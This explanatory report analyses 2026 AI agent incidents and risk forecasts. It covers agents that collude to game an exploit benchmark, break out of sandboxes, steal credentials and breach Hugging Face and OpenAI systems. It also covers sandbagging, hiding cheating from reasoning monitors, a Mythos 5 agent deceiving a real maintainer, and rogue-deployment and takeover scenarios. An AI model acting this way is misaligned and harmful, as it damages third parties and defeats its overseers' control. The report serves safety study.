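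About 24% of the agents objected. They checked the fakes, warned others, filed complaints and suggested better verification, but they could not stop the cheating. Behaviour varied widely even among agents running under the same rules, and the dishonest minority still determined the result.

It is unclear how far this applies to real incidents. The Cooperative AI Foundation, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, notes that OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face incident were unlikely to find their shared message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Agents that cheat may therefore find one another, which would make their influence on one another look stronger than it was. Vaid avoids this problem by choosing what each agent sees, but the experiments use simpler tasks.

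When a developer sets a threshold, the number of agents matters as well as the ability of each one. A tendency too rare to appear when testers run an agent alone might become common in a large team, where only one agent has to discover the shortcut.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, could make any of these rates misleading. In Anthropic's blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the supervisor in 55.1% of runs where it said the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of runs where it called the situation a test.

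If a model recognises a test in a proportion a of runs, and these two rates stay the same, testers will measure a blackmail rate of

6.5% × a + 55.1% × (1 − a).

If the model recognises the test 50% of the time, the result is about 31%. If it recognises the test 90% of the time, the result is about 11%. The model would seem much safer, though only its rate of recognising the test had changed.

The calculation assumes that the model's belief causes the difference in behaviour. The causation may partly run the other way, if a model already heading towards blackmail tends to treat the story as real. Recognising a test could also increase misbehaviour, because a model that thinks it is in a story might play the villain. Evaluation awareness means that results may understate or overstate how dangerous a model is, and understating it is the more dangerous error.

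Summerfield and colleagues question some of the evidence that models can tell when they are being tested. In one study, models could distinguish transcripts of tests from ordinary conversations. That doesn't prove that they notice when they are being tested themselves, just as software that can sort indoor photographs from outdoor ones can't necessarily tell whether its own computer is indoors. The blackmail results are stronger evidence, because the model commented on its own situation and its behaviour varied with what it said.

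Another worry is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms to hide an ability. In one of Apollo's 2024 tests, a model had the goal of advancing mathematical research but read that its developers would not deploy it if it answered more than 50% of the questions correctly. It scored worse than it did without this information, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. Summerfield and colleagues find another sandbagging study less convincing because researchers instructed or trained the models to hide what they knew, so the results mainly show that models follow instructions.

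Newer models still try this, but not always competently. Apollo tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for sandbagging, and Forkast reports that the model tried to game the test. In about 70% of the samples where it tried, it completely misjudged what Apollo was measuring, so its strategy did not suit the test. A later model that guessed correctly could be much harder to assess, and a developer might wrongly conclude that it lacked a dangerous ability.

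Researchers often rely on a model's written reasoning to find out whether it has recognised a test or chosen to cheat. AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. Forkast argues that GPT-5.6 Sol had learned not to reveal that it knew it was being tested, which would be difficult to confirm from the text it wrote.

Google has shown how training can make this problem worse. Dragan and Popa describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. Someone who read only the reasoning would have overestimated how much the cheating had fallen, because the model had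 partly learned not to write about it.

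## Incidents with real agents

Between January and July 2026, AI agents broke into real companies' systems and tried to deceive real people. All were taking part in cybersecurity tests and had instructions to attack something, but the testers meant the targets to be simulated or isolated. The incidents avoid one weakness of staged experiments, because the victims were real even when the agents seemed to think otherwise. But nobody varied one detail at a time, so it is hard to separate the model's effect from that of a badly designed test.

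### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform on which researchers share AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, which measures whether they can turn a flaw in a program into a working attack. Each agent gets a target program and one flaw to exploit, and proves it succeeded by retrieving a "flag", a piece of hidden data. To measure the agents' full ability, OpenAI ran them without the filters that block hacking in its public products. It intended them to work alone, in sandboxes with no internet access.

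Many of the tasks are impossible. It isn't always easy to tell whether a flaw can be exploited, and ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be broken into in the specified way. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any of the company's models. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

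The agents shared an internal service for downloading software. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task used the service to leave a message asking for help. Other agents found it, and within a few hours more than 50 were writing to one another. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never took part. About 95% of those involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

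Within hours, the group had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. But some agents had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They therefore set out to deceive or tamper with the scorer, and hoped to find records on Hugging Face showing how it worked. On 10 July, one agent found login details that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet, and shared them. The next day, agents got into Hugging Face's servers in an attack that about 700 of them joined.

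METR judged that the agents were motivated more by learning about the scorer than by stealing answers, since many were already confident that their tasks had no solution. OpenAI gives more weight to the search for solutions, though it also describes agents that kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the correct flag. The effort was pointless because OpenAI's version of the scorer checked only the flag, so the agents could have passed by submitting it on the first night. Many agents also looked for ways to conceal how they had obtained their answers, apparently to fool the scorer rather than people.

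The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four of its private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. Their activity fell sharply on 12 July, when many of their runs ended at the same moment for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face cut off the remaining access on 13 July. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous agent had attacked it, but it did not know whose agent it was (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). OpenAI identified the agents as its own on 20 July and announced this the next day.

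### How agents drew one another in

The 1,200 agents had different tasks and were scored separately, but some gave up their own chances of success to help others. METR describes one agent that issued about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board while it was active. It appointed "recruiters", which looked for agents with little computing budget left and urged them to run experiments that would probably ruin their own task. Some of these agents crashed after sending useful information back to the group. METR thinks the group reached several milestones that no agent of similar ability could have reached alone.

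Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. They generally recognised that the attack was outside their task. One agent, whose reasoning OpenAI quotes, had decided it should not harm real systems and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and carried on. In Vaid's experiments, agents that rarely cheated alone also cheated after seeing a teammate succeed, but the agents in this attack received direct requests as well as seeing others' example.

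Some agents refused to join the attack. One wrote in its reasoning that it was "clearly unethical. We won't." When another agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, a third objected that this amounted to manipulating a real person. A few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. These agents probably had much the same training as the ones that joined, since nearly all the agents on the board ran on a single model. A model's propensity in such a situation is therefore a range of behaviours, and the most reckless agents can determine what happens to the victim.

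The theory of instrumental goals predicted part of this. OpenAI found that some agents went beyond what would help with their own task and began to collect access and login details because these might be useful to the group. Bostrom's argument requires only a final goal and some means that serve it, and here the final goal was apparently just a passing score on a test. But METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

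### Missed warnings

The behaviour began before July. On 12 May, during training, an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking other agents to upload it. Others found the note and began leaving their own. By 26 May, agents had also found a way onto the internet, and a team inside OpenAI noticed both the notes and the internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff traced the activity to agents using the software service to exchange messages, and advised that the run did not need to stop.

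On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded and crashed the service. Security staff then discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. The staff closed the route the agents had used and rebuilt the service, which also wiped the message board. According to OpenAI, the people in charge of the response did not know that the board existed or why it mattered. Testing resumed on 7 July, and a new board appeared the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

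OpenAI has since reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model. As the training went on, agents more often sent each other unauthorised messages and cheated in complicated ways, such as searching for hidden files and evaluation code. Training then reinforced the cheating. A developer tracking these rates might therefore have seen the propensity growing weeks before anyone outside the company was affected.

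OpenAI also tested how much its usual safeguards would have helped. With ChatGPT's normal instructions and software, a model's tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI's current system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. Both results come from OpenAI, which improved its monitoring for the investigation after it knew what to look for. The results still suggest that the danger depended heavily on the setting as well as the model.

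### OpenAI's own systems on 19 July

The attack on Hugging Face was over by 13 July, but agents then turned to OpenAI's internal networks. On 19 July, agents in one run used a recently published software flaw to break out of their isolated environment and take control of the machine it ran on. In a separate run that day, agents found keys and code that earlier agents had left in shared storage, and used them to regain administrator access to the software service. They then took control of a group of research computers and obtained credentials for several other internal systems. They also opened connections that may have exposed a small part of OpenAI's infrastructure to the internet.

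An alert about unusual account activity that day started the investigation that led to Hugging Face. Early on 20 July, responders deleted 22 agent-created administrator accounts and disabled 311 software repositories that the agents had used for messages. By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model and its derivatives.

The agents that found the leftover keys ran on a different internal model, from the same family as OpenAI's later Astra model. OpenAI does not indicate that they had been in contact with the agents that left the keys, but they began with much of the work already done. Testers normally give each agent a clean environment to measure what it can do from scratch. After 13 July, an agent at OpenAI could do more than that because it could use what many earlier agents had left behind.

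### What the investigators could see

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR investigated the Hugging Face attack with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, spoke to nine of its researchers in some depth and examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' unedited reasoning. OpenAI also gave them the contents of the main message board.

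At first, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. In a sample chosen that way, almost every agent looks like an attacker. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied the transcripts of nearly all the agents that had used the board, whether or not they took part in the attack. To check for gaps, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the activity on the board, so the numbers of agents and messages are fairly reliable.

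The findings about motive are less certain. Most transcripts were far too long for a person to read, so the investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, to search and summarise them. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol made errors, often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about and could make deceptive behaviour look more innocent than it was. The investigators could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately, though they saw no specific case of this. They could not run the research model because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

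OpenAI and METR had also agreed on seven questions and a period that ended on 13 July. The investigators did not examine the earlier message boards, how training had produced the behaviour, or the events of 19 July. OpenAI could remove anything not already public. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. It also admits that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

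### The AI Security Institute's test

On 25 July, four days after OpenAI's announcement, AISI began a routine comparison of two cyber ranges. It ran seven models a total of 122 times. On the morning of 28 July, its security team noticed data leaving one of the test systems through a network that hides where traffic comes from. Within about an hour, AISI had stopped every run. It then found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

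In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the code. The maintainer refused. The agent also sent files and messages to real people to persuade them, or their AI coding assistants, to run harmful code. At least one recipient was suspicious enough to open the code in a secure environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases human vigilance had only narrowly prevented it.

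These agents reached the internet without breaking out of anything, because AISI had given them access so that they could download tools. AISI had also switched off the developers' misuse filters. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents' instructions listed the simulated networks they were allowed to attack and several systems they were not, but did not specify what they were allowed to do on the internet. AISI had thought that models with alignment training would not need to be told.

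Some of the prompts were also faulty and led agents to believe, wrongly, that they could solve the task only by going beyond its limits. The misconduct at OpenAI also followed an apparently impossible task, and AISI thinks such tasks push models towards more transgressive solutions. But in some runs the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly and still went beyond its limits, so apparent impossibility can't be the whole explanation.

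Scientific American reports that AISI considered the Mythos 5 case its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so. AISI can't say when the agent knew that its actions were real, and its findings so far are mixed.

This incident seems unlikely to have been a publicity stunt, because a government body with nothing to sell discovered it and had to admit that it had given the agents open internet access without watching them as they worked. According to Out-Law, some commentators wondered whether the summer's incidents were meant to advertise how powerful the developers' new models were.

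### Why 19 actions don't give a rate

Agents misbehaved in 10 of the 122 runs, or 8%, but this is not a reliable estimate of how often agents misbehave in general, because the runs were neither independent nor alike. If they had been both, the 95% confidence interval would be about 4% to 15%, which is precise enough to be useful.

The result depends on how many runs AISI gave each model. Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions happened in a single run, so the other nine affected runs must have been Mythos 5's. Mythos 5 was therefore affected in 21% of its 43 runs, compared with 3% of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 and none of the 44 runs with the other five models. At the same rate, using Mythos 5 for all 122 runs would have produced about 26 affected runs, while leaving it out would have reduced the total to one in 79.

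The runs also influenced one another. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for using accounts it had set up, and later agents found and used them. GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. Without what the first agent left behind, some of the 10 runs might have been uneventful. AISI says the 19 actions came mainly from one sustained line of activity by one agent, so they are more like steps in a single incident than 19 separate incidents.

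Statisticians can estimate how much information such connections remove. If n runs fall into groups of m, and runs in the same group resemble one another with a correlation of ρ, they are worth only about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent runs. Suppose all 43 of Mythos 5's runs belong to one group with a correlation of 0.2, a figure chosen only for illustration. They would then be worth 43 / 9.4, or between four and five independent runs, which is far too few to estimate a rate.

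Even a precise rate would apply only to agents with instructions to hack, open internet access, no misuse filters and, in some cases, a faulty prompt. AISI says it can't tell how likely the behaviour is under other conditions. The 19 actions do show that the behaviour is possible. This had been in doubt, at least for agents deceiving real people without being asked to.

### Anthropic searches its records

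OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to look for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which Anthropic published on 30 July 2026, describes three cases in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations during tests built by Irregular. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

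In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of its data. In another test, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on the public registry that supplies most Python programs. It had needed an email address to open an account there, and at one stage it tried to find money for a phone number so that it could get one. Fifteen real systems installed the package within about an hour, and Mythos 5 used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's systems but stopped when it realised they were real.

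Anthropic first said these incidents were closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models believed the targets were part of the exercise. In a later assessment, it withdrew much of this, saying it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed.

The company changed its mind partly because of an experiment. Researchers edited the evidence in the original transcript and restarted Mythos 5 from various points in it. When they made it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged the possible harm more often but mostly attacked anyway. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise that the system was real when shown the same evidence without the earlier part of the transcript. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed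 it to continue. The company also describes its models as reckless because they kept going when this could cause harm.

The research model's good behaviour was also less reassuring than it first seemed. When Anthropic restarted it in the same way, it continued the attack in most of the new runs. Opus 4.7 responded better to evidence. It had recognised that the company was real but assumed it was a permitted target, and it attacked significantly less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

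On 29 July, the same contractor, Irregular, told OpenAI that one of OpenAI's models had exploited a real website whose address matched the name of a fictional target, again because of a configuration error (OpenAI).

| Test | How agents reached the internet | Extent | How people found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ExploitGym runs | Broke through OpenAI's controls | About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the attack, and OpenAI later traced it to its own agents |
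| AISI's cyber ranges | AISI allowed it | 19 actions in 10 runs | AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic |
| Irregular's tests of Claude | Configuration error | 4 incidents in 7 runs | Anthropic searched old transcripts |
| Irregular's test of an OpenAI model | Configuration error | 1 website | Irregular told OpenAI |

### Counting incidents

Incidents are easy to miss in a search, as Anthropic's fourth was. The company first examined 141,006 runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. While gathering transcripts for METR in August, it found a set that this search had overlooked. In one of those runs, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after trying and failing to abort its task.

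Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those, finding the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. Like METR's investigation, this review relied on a model to assess the behavior of related models. When Anthropic tested one kind of monitor on the Mythos 5 case, the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated and the model's actions as harmless.

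The first search gives a rate of six runs in 141,006, or one in about 23,500. The second gives seven in 481 million, or one in about 69 million. The models behaved the same way in both, but the second total includes a vast number of transcripts in which such an incident could not have happened. Calculating a useful rate would require the number of agents that had both a hard hacking task and a working route to real targets, which neither total provides.

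Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all announced incidents between 21 July and 4 August, but Anthropic's cases went back to January, and it found them because OpenAI's announcement had prompted it to look. By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. A count of published reports, such as the one kept by Reward Hacking in the Wild, therefore rises when companies search harder or become more willing to publish, as well as when agents behave worse.

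### How capable the agents had to be

None of the investigators found an agent pursuing a goal of its own. Anthropic says its models acted only to complete the exercise they had been given, and in some cases tried to stop. AISI says its agents were trying to complete the task it set, and METR traced the attack on Hugging Face to an attempt to pass a test. If the dangerous stage begins when an AI system forms its own goals, these incidents don't show that any model has reached it.

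They do show that a model can cause serious trouble without such ambitions. An agent that will break into a company to get a better test score is dangerous to that company, whatever it would do with more power. Long before 2026, people who worried about loss of control had pointed out that a harmless goal does not guarantee harmless means. It is still a little surprising how modest the goals were.

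The incidents don't show a single level of ability at which dangerous autonomous goal pursuit begins. The ability an agent needs depends on how well the nearest real system is protected, and many systems are poorly protected. The attack on Hugging Face required agents to discover unknown flaws and combine them, which few earlier models could have done. In the three cases Anthropic first reported, Claude broke in through basic weaknesses such as poor passwords. The January incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6, a model that never completed AISI's range The Last Ones.

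Ability alone did not determine which agents joined the attack. OpenAI's research model was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, yet it accounted for 95% of the agents involved. Its training in persistence and collaboration may explain this, though the share also depends on how many agents of each kind OpenAI launched. OpenAI found that the model's agents were more likely to discover the message board when they used more reasoning effort on a task. Persistence makes an agent useful for long tasks, so a developer can't simply remove it.

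More recent models did better in Anthropic's attempts to recreate the incidents. Given a faulty hacking task with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is unsure how they would behave in a real one. Anthropic's tests before the incidents had not shown that Mythos 5 would behave so badly.

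### Whether the agents were "rogue"

Journalists soon called the agents rogue. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) refers to a "rogue AI incident", while AISI uses "unsanctioned" and OpenAI uses "misaligned". "Rogue" suggests that the agent is at fault, like an employee who has turned against an employer, rather than its maker, who would be responsible for a faulty machine.

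The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thinks the agents did what they were built to do. Much of the evidence supports this. OpenAI trained its research model to persist and to work with other agents, and the training rewarded elaborate cheating. The testers told the agents to hack, removed the filters and accidentally gave many of them tasks they could not complete. On this account, the training and the tests explain the agents' behavior without any need to suppose that they rebelled.

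But "built to do" can mean what the training rewarded or what the developers wanted, and in these cases the two differed. ExploitGym instructed each agent to use only the specified flaw. The agents discussed this limit at length and put enormous effort into getting around it. They may have been doing what their training rewarded, but they were not following their instructions, and a company that deploys an agent has only the instructions to rely on.

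Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, thinks that agents from different developers share a tendency to go far outside their tasks, and that it is hard to remove. OpenAI and Anthropic train their models separately, and agents from both did this. The 30% figure for Anthropic's newer models suggests that the tendency has persisted despite attempts to remove it. The evidence that it is widespread is weaker, because it comes from two companies and one kind of test, and several cases involved the same contractor's faulty configuration. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its authorised target in the company's own tests, which may also show that training can greatly reduce the tendency.

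The two readings are compatible, since Mitchell's concerns where the behaviour comes from and Hobbhahn's concerns how common and persistent it is. They differ more over what would prevent it. If the main problem is bad tests, solvable tasks and clear limits should mostly be enough, and clearer limits did help with Opus 4.7. Both measures would probably have helped less with Mythos 5. In some AISI runs it went outside its task even when it had the means to solve it properly, and in Anthropic's experiments it kept attacking until it had unambiguous evidence that the target was real.

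## Expert assessments and forecasts

Five months before the attack on Hugging Face, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judged that AI systems could not yet cause a loss of control. Their *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from more than 100 experts, found the relevant abilities only in rudimentary form and in particular laboratory settings. Models that tried to deceive people or get around oversight typically failed in basic ways or were caught.

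Bengio and colleagues reached this judgment partly because agents lost track of long tasks, often couldn't adapt to unexpected obstacles, and couldn't reliably complete key steps of self-replication, such as passing an identity check to rent computers. Their main reason was that a system would have to combine several abilities in sequence, over a long period and in the real world, which was beyond the systems of the time. Some of the evidence was already old, since the chart of replication skills showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released a year earlier, and the even older GPT-4o.

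### What the summer changed

The incidents of July 2026 weaken the claim about combining abilities the most. No single OpenAI agent carried out the whole attack on Hugging Face, but the agents divided the work and left one another messages, so the attack continued after individual runs ended. The finding that a lone agent loses track of its task may therefore be weak evidence about a group. In June, METR (2026) had noted that agents could recreate some complex programs without seeing the source code, a task that would take a person weeks. The claim about long tasks was therefore also out of date, at least for software with a clear specification.

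Relying on people to notice is also harder, given that OpenAI's staff missed warnings and Anthropic took months to find its own incidents.

Other parts of the judgement still stand. None of the incidents was a loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it, because the operators could still shut the agents down. All of the incidents also happened in hacking tests, not in ordinary use.

### Why "low risk" is a judgement with a short life

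METR has studied a narrower danger, the rogue deployment, in which agents run inside an AI company without its knowledge or permission. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), based on a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not robust ones.

Anthropic's assessment of its own models has become less reassuring. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (October 2025) judged the risk that misaligned actions by its models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026, Anthropic rated this risk "low". The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) adds that the company kept its rating for automated research at "low", but with less conviction, because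 its best task-based tests had saturated.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm unnoticed. It also argues that they are very unlikely to have a severe misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere and that the company has missed. If the models are misaligned only in certain situations, the report says safeguards will probably prevent a catastrophe. If the misalignment is pervasive, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that safeguards will do so, so the argument relies mostly on the first two claims.

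Anthropic supports the second claim with four kinds of evidence: its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models to be misaligned, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of their alignment. Each alone supports no conclusion stronger than "unlikely". If each would miss a badly misaligned model one time in three, and their errors were independent, all four would miss it about 1% of the time (1/3^4, or 1/81). If they shared a blind spot, the figure could be close to one in three. Models that recognise tests could create such a blind spot, because they would distort both the current tests and the company's experience with earlier models. Anthropic lists undetected evaluation awareness among the limitations of its argument.

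In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. The review was fairly light and based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

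A simplified calculation shows why this is an uncomfortable basis for agreement. Let c be the chance that a model could carry out a catastrophic plan, m the chance that it would try if it could, and f the chance that safeguards would then fail. The risk is

c × m × f.

Suppose, for illustration, that c is 1%. The risk then can't exceed 1%, even if nobody knows anything about m or f. If a later model raises c to 60%, the developer has to show that m × f is below about 1.7%, or one in 60, to keep the risk at 1%. So as c rises, even if the model's motives get no worse, the case for safety depends more on evidence about motives and safeguards, and Jurkovic and colleagues found that evidence inadequate.

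It is also unclear how much time there is to improve that evidence. In September 2026, Cotra argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can confidently put a limit on the risk even over a few months, because AI research might suddenly speed itself up. Cotra also thinks companies' safety claims are too imprecise for an outsider to verify or disprove. She wants investigators to publish enough of their evidence for other scientists to reach their own conclusions. METR's assessment of research at Anthropic was heavily redacted, which shows how difficult this is.

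### Forecasts from individuals

Cotra made one of the most specific forecasts in late August 2026, after helping investigate the Hugging Face attack. She thought leading agents would probably be able to establish a covert, lasting rogue deployment inside an AI company within six months. She also thought another jump in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness like the one she had just seen might motivate them to try.

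From there, she thought a takeover could follow. The agents would recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring, while the company handed over more of its work to them. By then, governments and armed forces might depend on the same systems. Her six-month figure applies only to the first step. She also wrote that, compared with the cheating of six months earlier, the incident felt more than halfway to a full takeover. She was giving an impression of distance rather than estimating the probability of a takeover.

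The weakest inference is probably the one from fooling a scorer to fooling people. The agents at OpenAI made little effort to hide from human investigators. Cotra thinks they could easily have hidden if they had focused on it. She may be right, since some had experimented with disguising the commands they ran. But staying hidden for months is much harder than getting a test score by the end of the week.

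In November, Paul Christiano, who helped develop the technique of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, Forbes Australia reported. He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. The summer's incidents fit the concern about gaming well. They are weaker evidence for a takeover, because agents trying to get a high score may not need to take over the world to get it.

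Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about advanced AI, are more pessimistic about the outcome but vaguer about the date. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (August 2025) would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and said they would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. They see no reason for progress to stop at the human level. In the board game Go, AI went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest in about a year. They forecast human extinction if someone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods and understanding.

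Some people who worry about future AI systems are much less worried about present ones. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) that he considered most language models of the time "pretty well aligned". He said he would probably trust the considered values of Claude 3 Opus over those of a typical person, though he called it a close call. He remained very worried about later models.

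Others doubt that there is a dangerous moment to predict. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) defends the view that AI is comparable to electricity or the internet. On this view, its effects may be enormous but will arrive over decades, as people and institutions adopt it, which leaves time to adapt and keep control. In *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, an interview with Lehmann (2026), Kaplan still rejected the predictions of doom after the summer's incidents.

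The summer's events don't settle this dispute. Agents did things that few people had expected so soon, which counts against timelines of decades. But the victims and operators dealt with them as they would with other intruders, by cutting off access and deleting accounts.

### How past forecasts turned out

Nobody can yet score a forecast of takeover in 2029, but we can check how well people predicted the last 18 months of AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts by AI researchers, company leaders, the public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events.

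| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd's own) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd's own) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
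| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI researchers did better but still expected progress to be too slow, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests, as a rule of thumb, that what the leaders expected in six months generally took six to 18 months. *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely fast progress that many readers found far-fetched, also did well, with events moving at 70% to 90% of its pace.

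Todd thinks he went wrong partly because he misread small numbers. When measuring steady progress, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings. It would be easy to make the same mistake with tests of dangerous abilities. In Palisade's replication test, one model succeeded 6% of the time, and another released only nine months later succeeded 81% of the time.

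This record is a good reason to forecast earlier dates for AI capabilities, but a much weaker reason to raise the odds of a takeover. The questions in the table concern test scores and sales, and someone can be right about both and wrong about whether capable agents will turn on their operators. Forecasters were more accurate about AI's economic effects. Most of them, including Todd, expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd says there hasn't been one. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly count that in their favour.

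### What would count as being right

Few of these forecasts describe an event that everyone would recognise. Christiano doesn't put a number on "high risk". Cotra's forecast has a date, but it concerns what agents will be able to do, so it could be correct even if no rogue deployment ever appears. A successful rogue deployment might also stay hidden. Bensinger and colleagues quote a more precise forecast from Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, who gives a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years. They also quote him putting the existential threat at more than 50%, without specifying a time period.

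The term "loss of control" covers very different events. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, describes a 2025 US Senate bill whose definition would include an AI system acting contrary to instructions or beyond its intended scope. Read literally, that definition covers several events in July 2026, but nothing has yet met the definition used by Bengio and colleagues. Two experts who expect exactly the same events could therefore give probabilities of 100% and 5% for "loss of control by 2027".

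Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose watching for signs instead of predicting a date. They borrow a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of an attack, which separates indicators (behaviour that would be worrying in theory) from indications (documented cases of it). Their seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised acquisition of resources, competent pursuit of the wrong goal, and a gradual drift away from alignment during use. By February 2026 they had already found cases of all seven, so the presence of an indicator is no longer much of a warning. The warning levels depend more on where the behaviour occurs and how often:

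- **Level 0:** no indicators in research, testing or real use.
- **Level 1:** indicators only in research or controlled tests.
- **Level 2:** isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator.
- **Level 3:** several incidents in real use that form a consistent pattern.
- **Level 4:** widespread incidents in real use, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, and measurable harm.
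- **Level 5:** controls have broken down, corrective measures don't work, and there is harm on a large scale.

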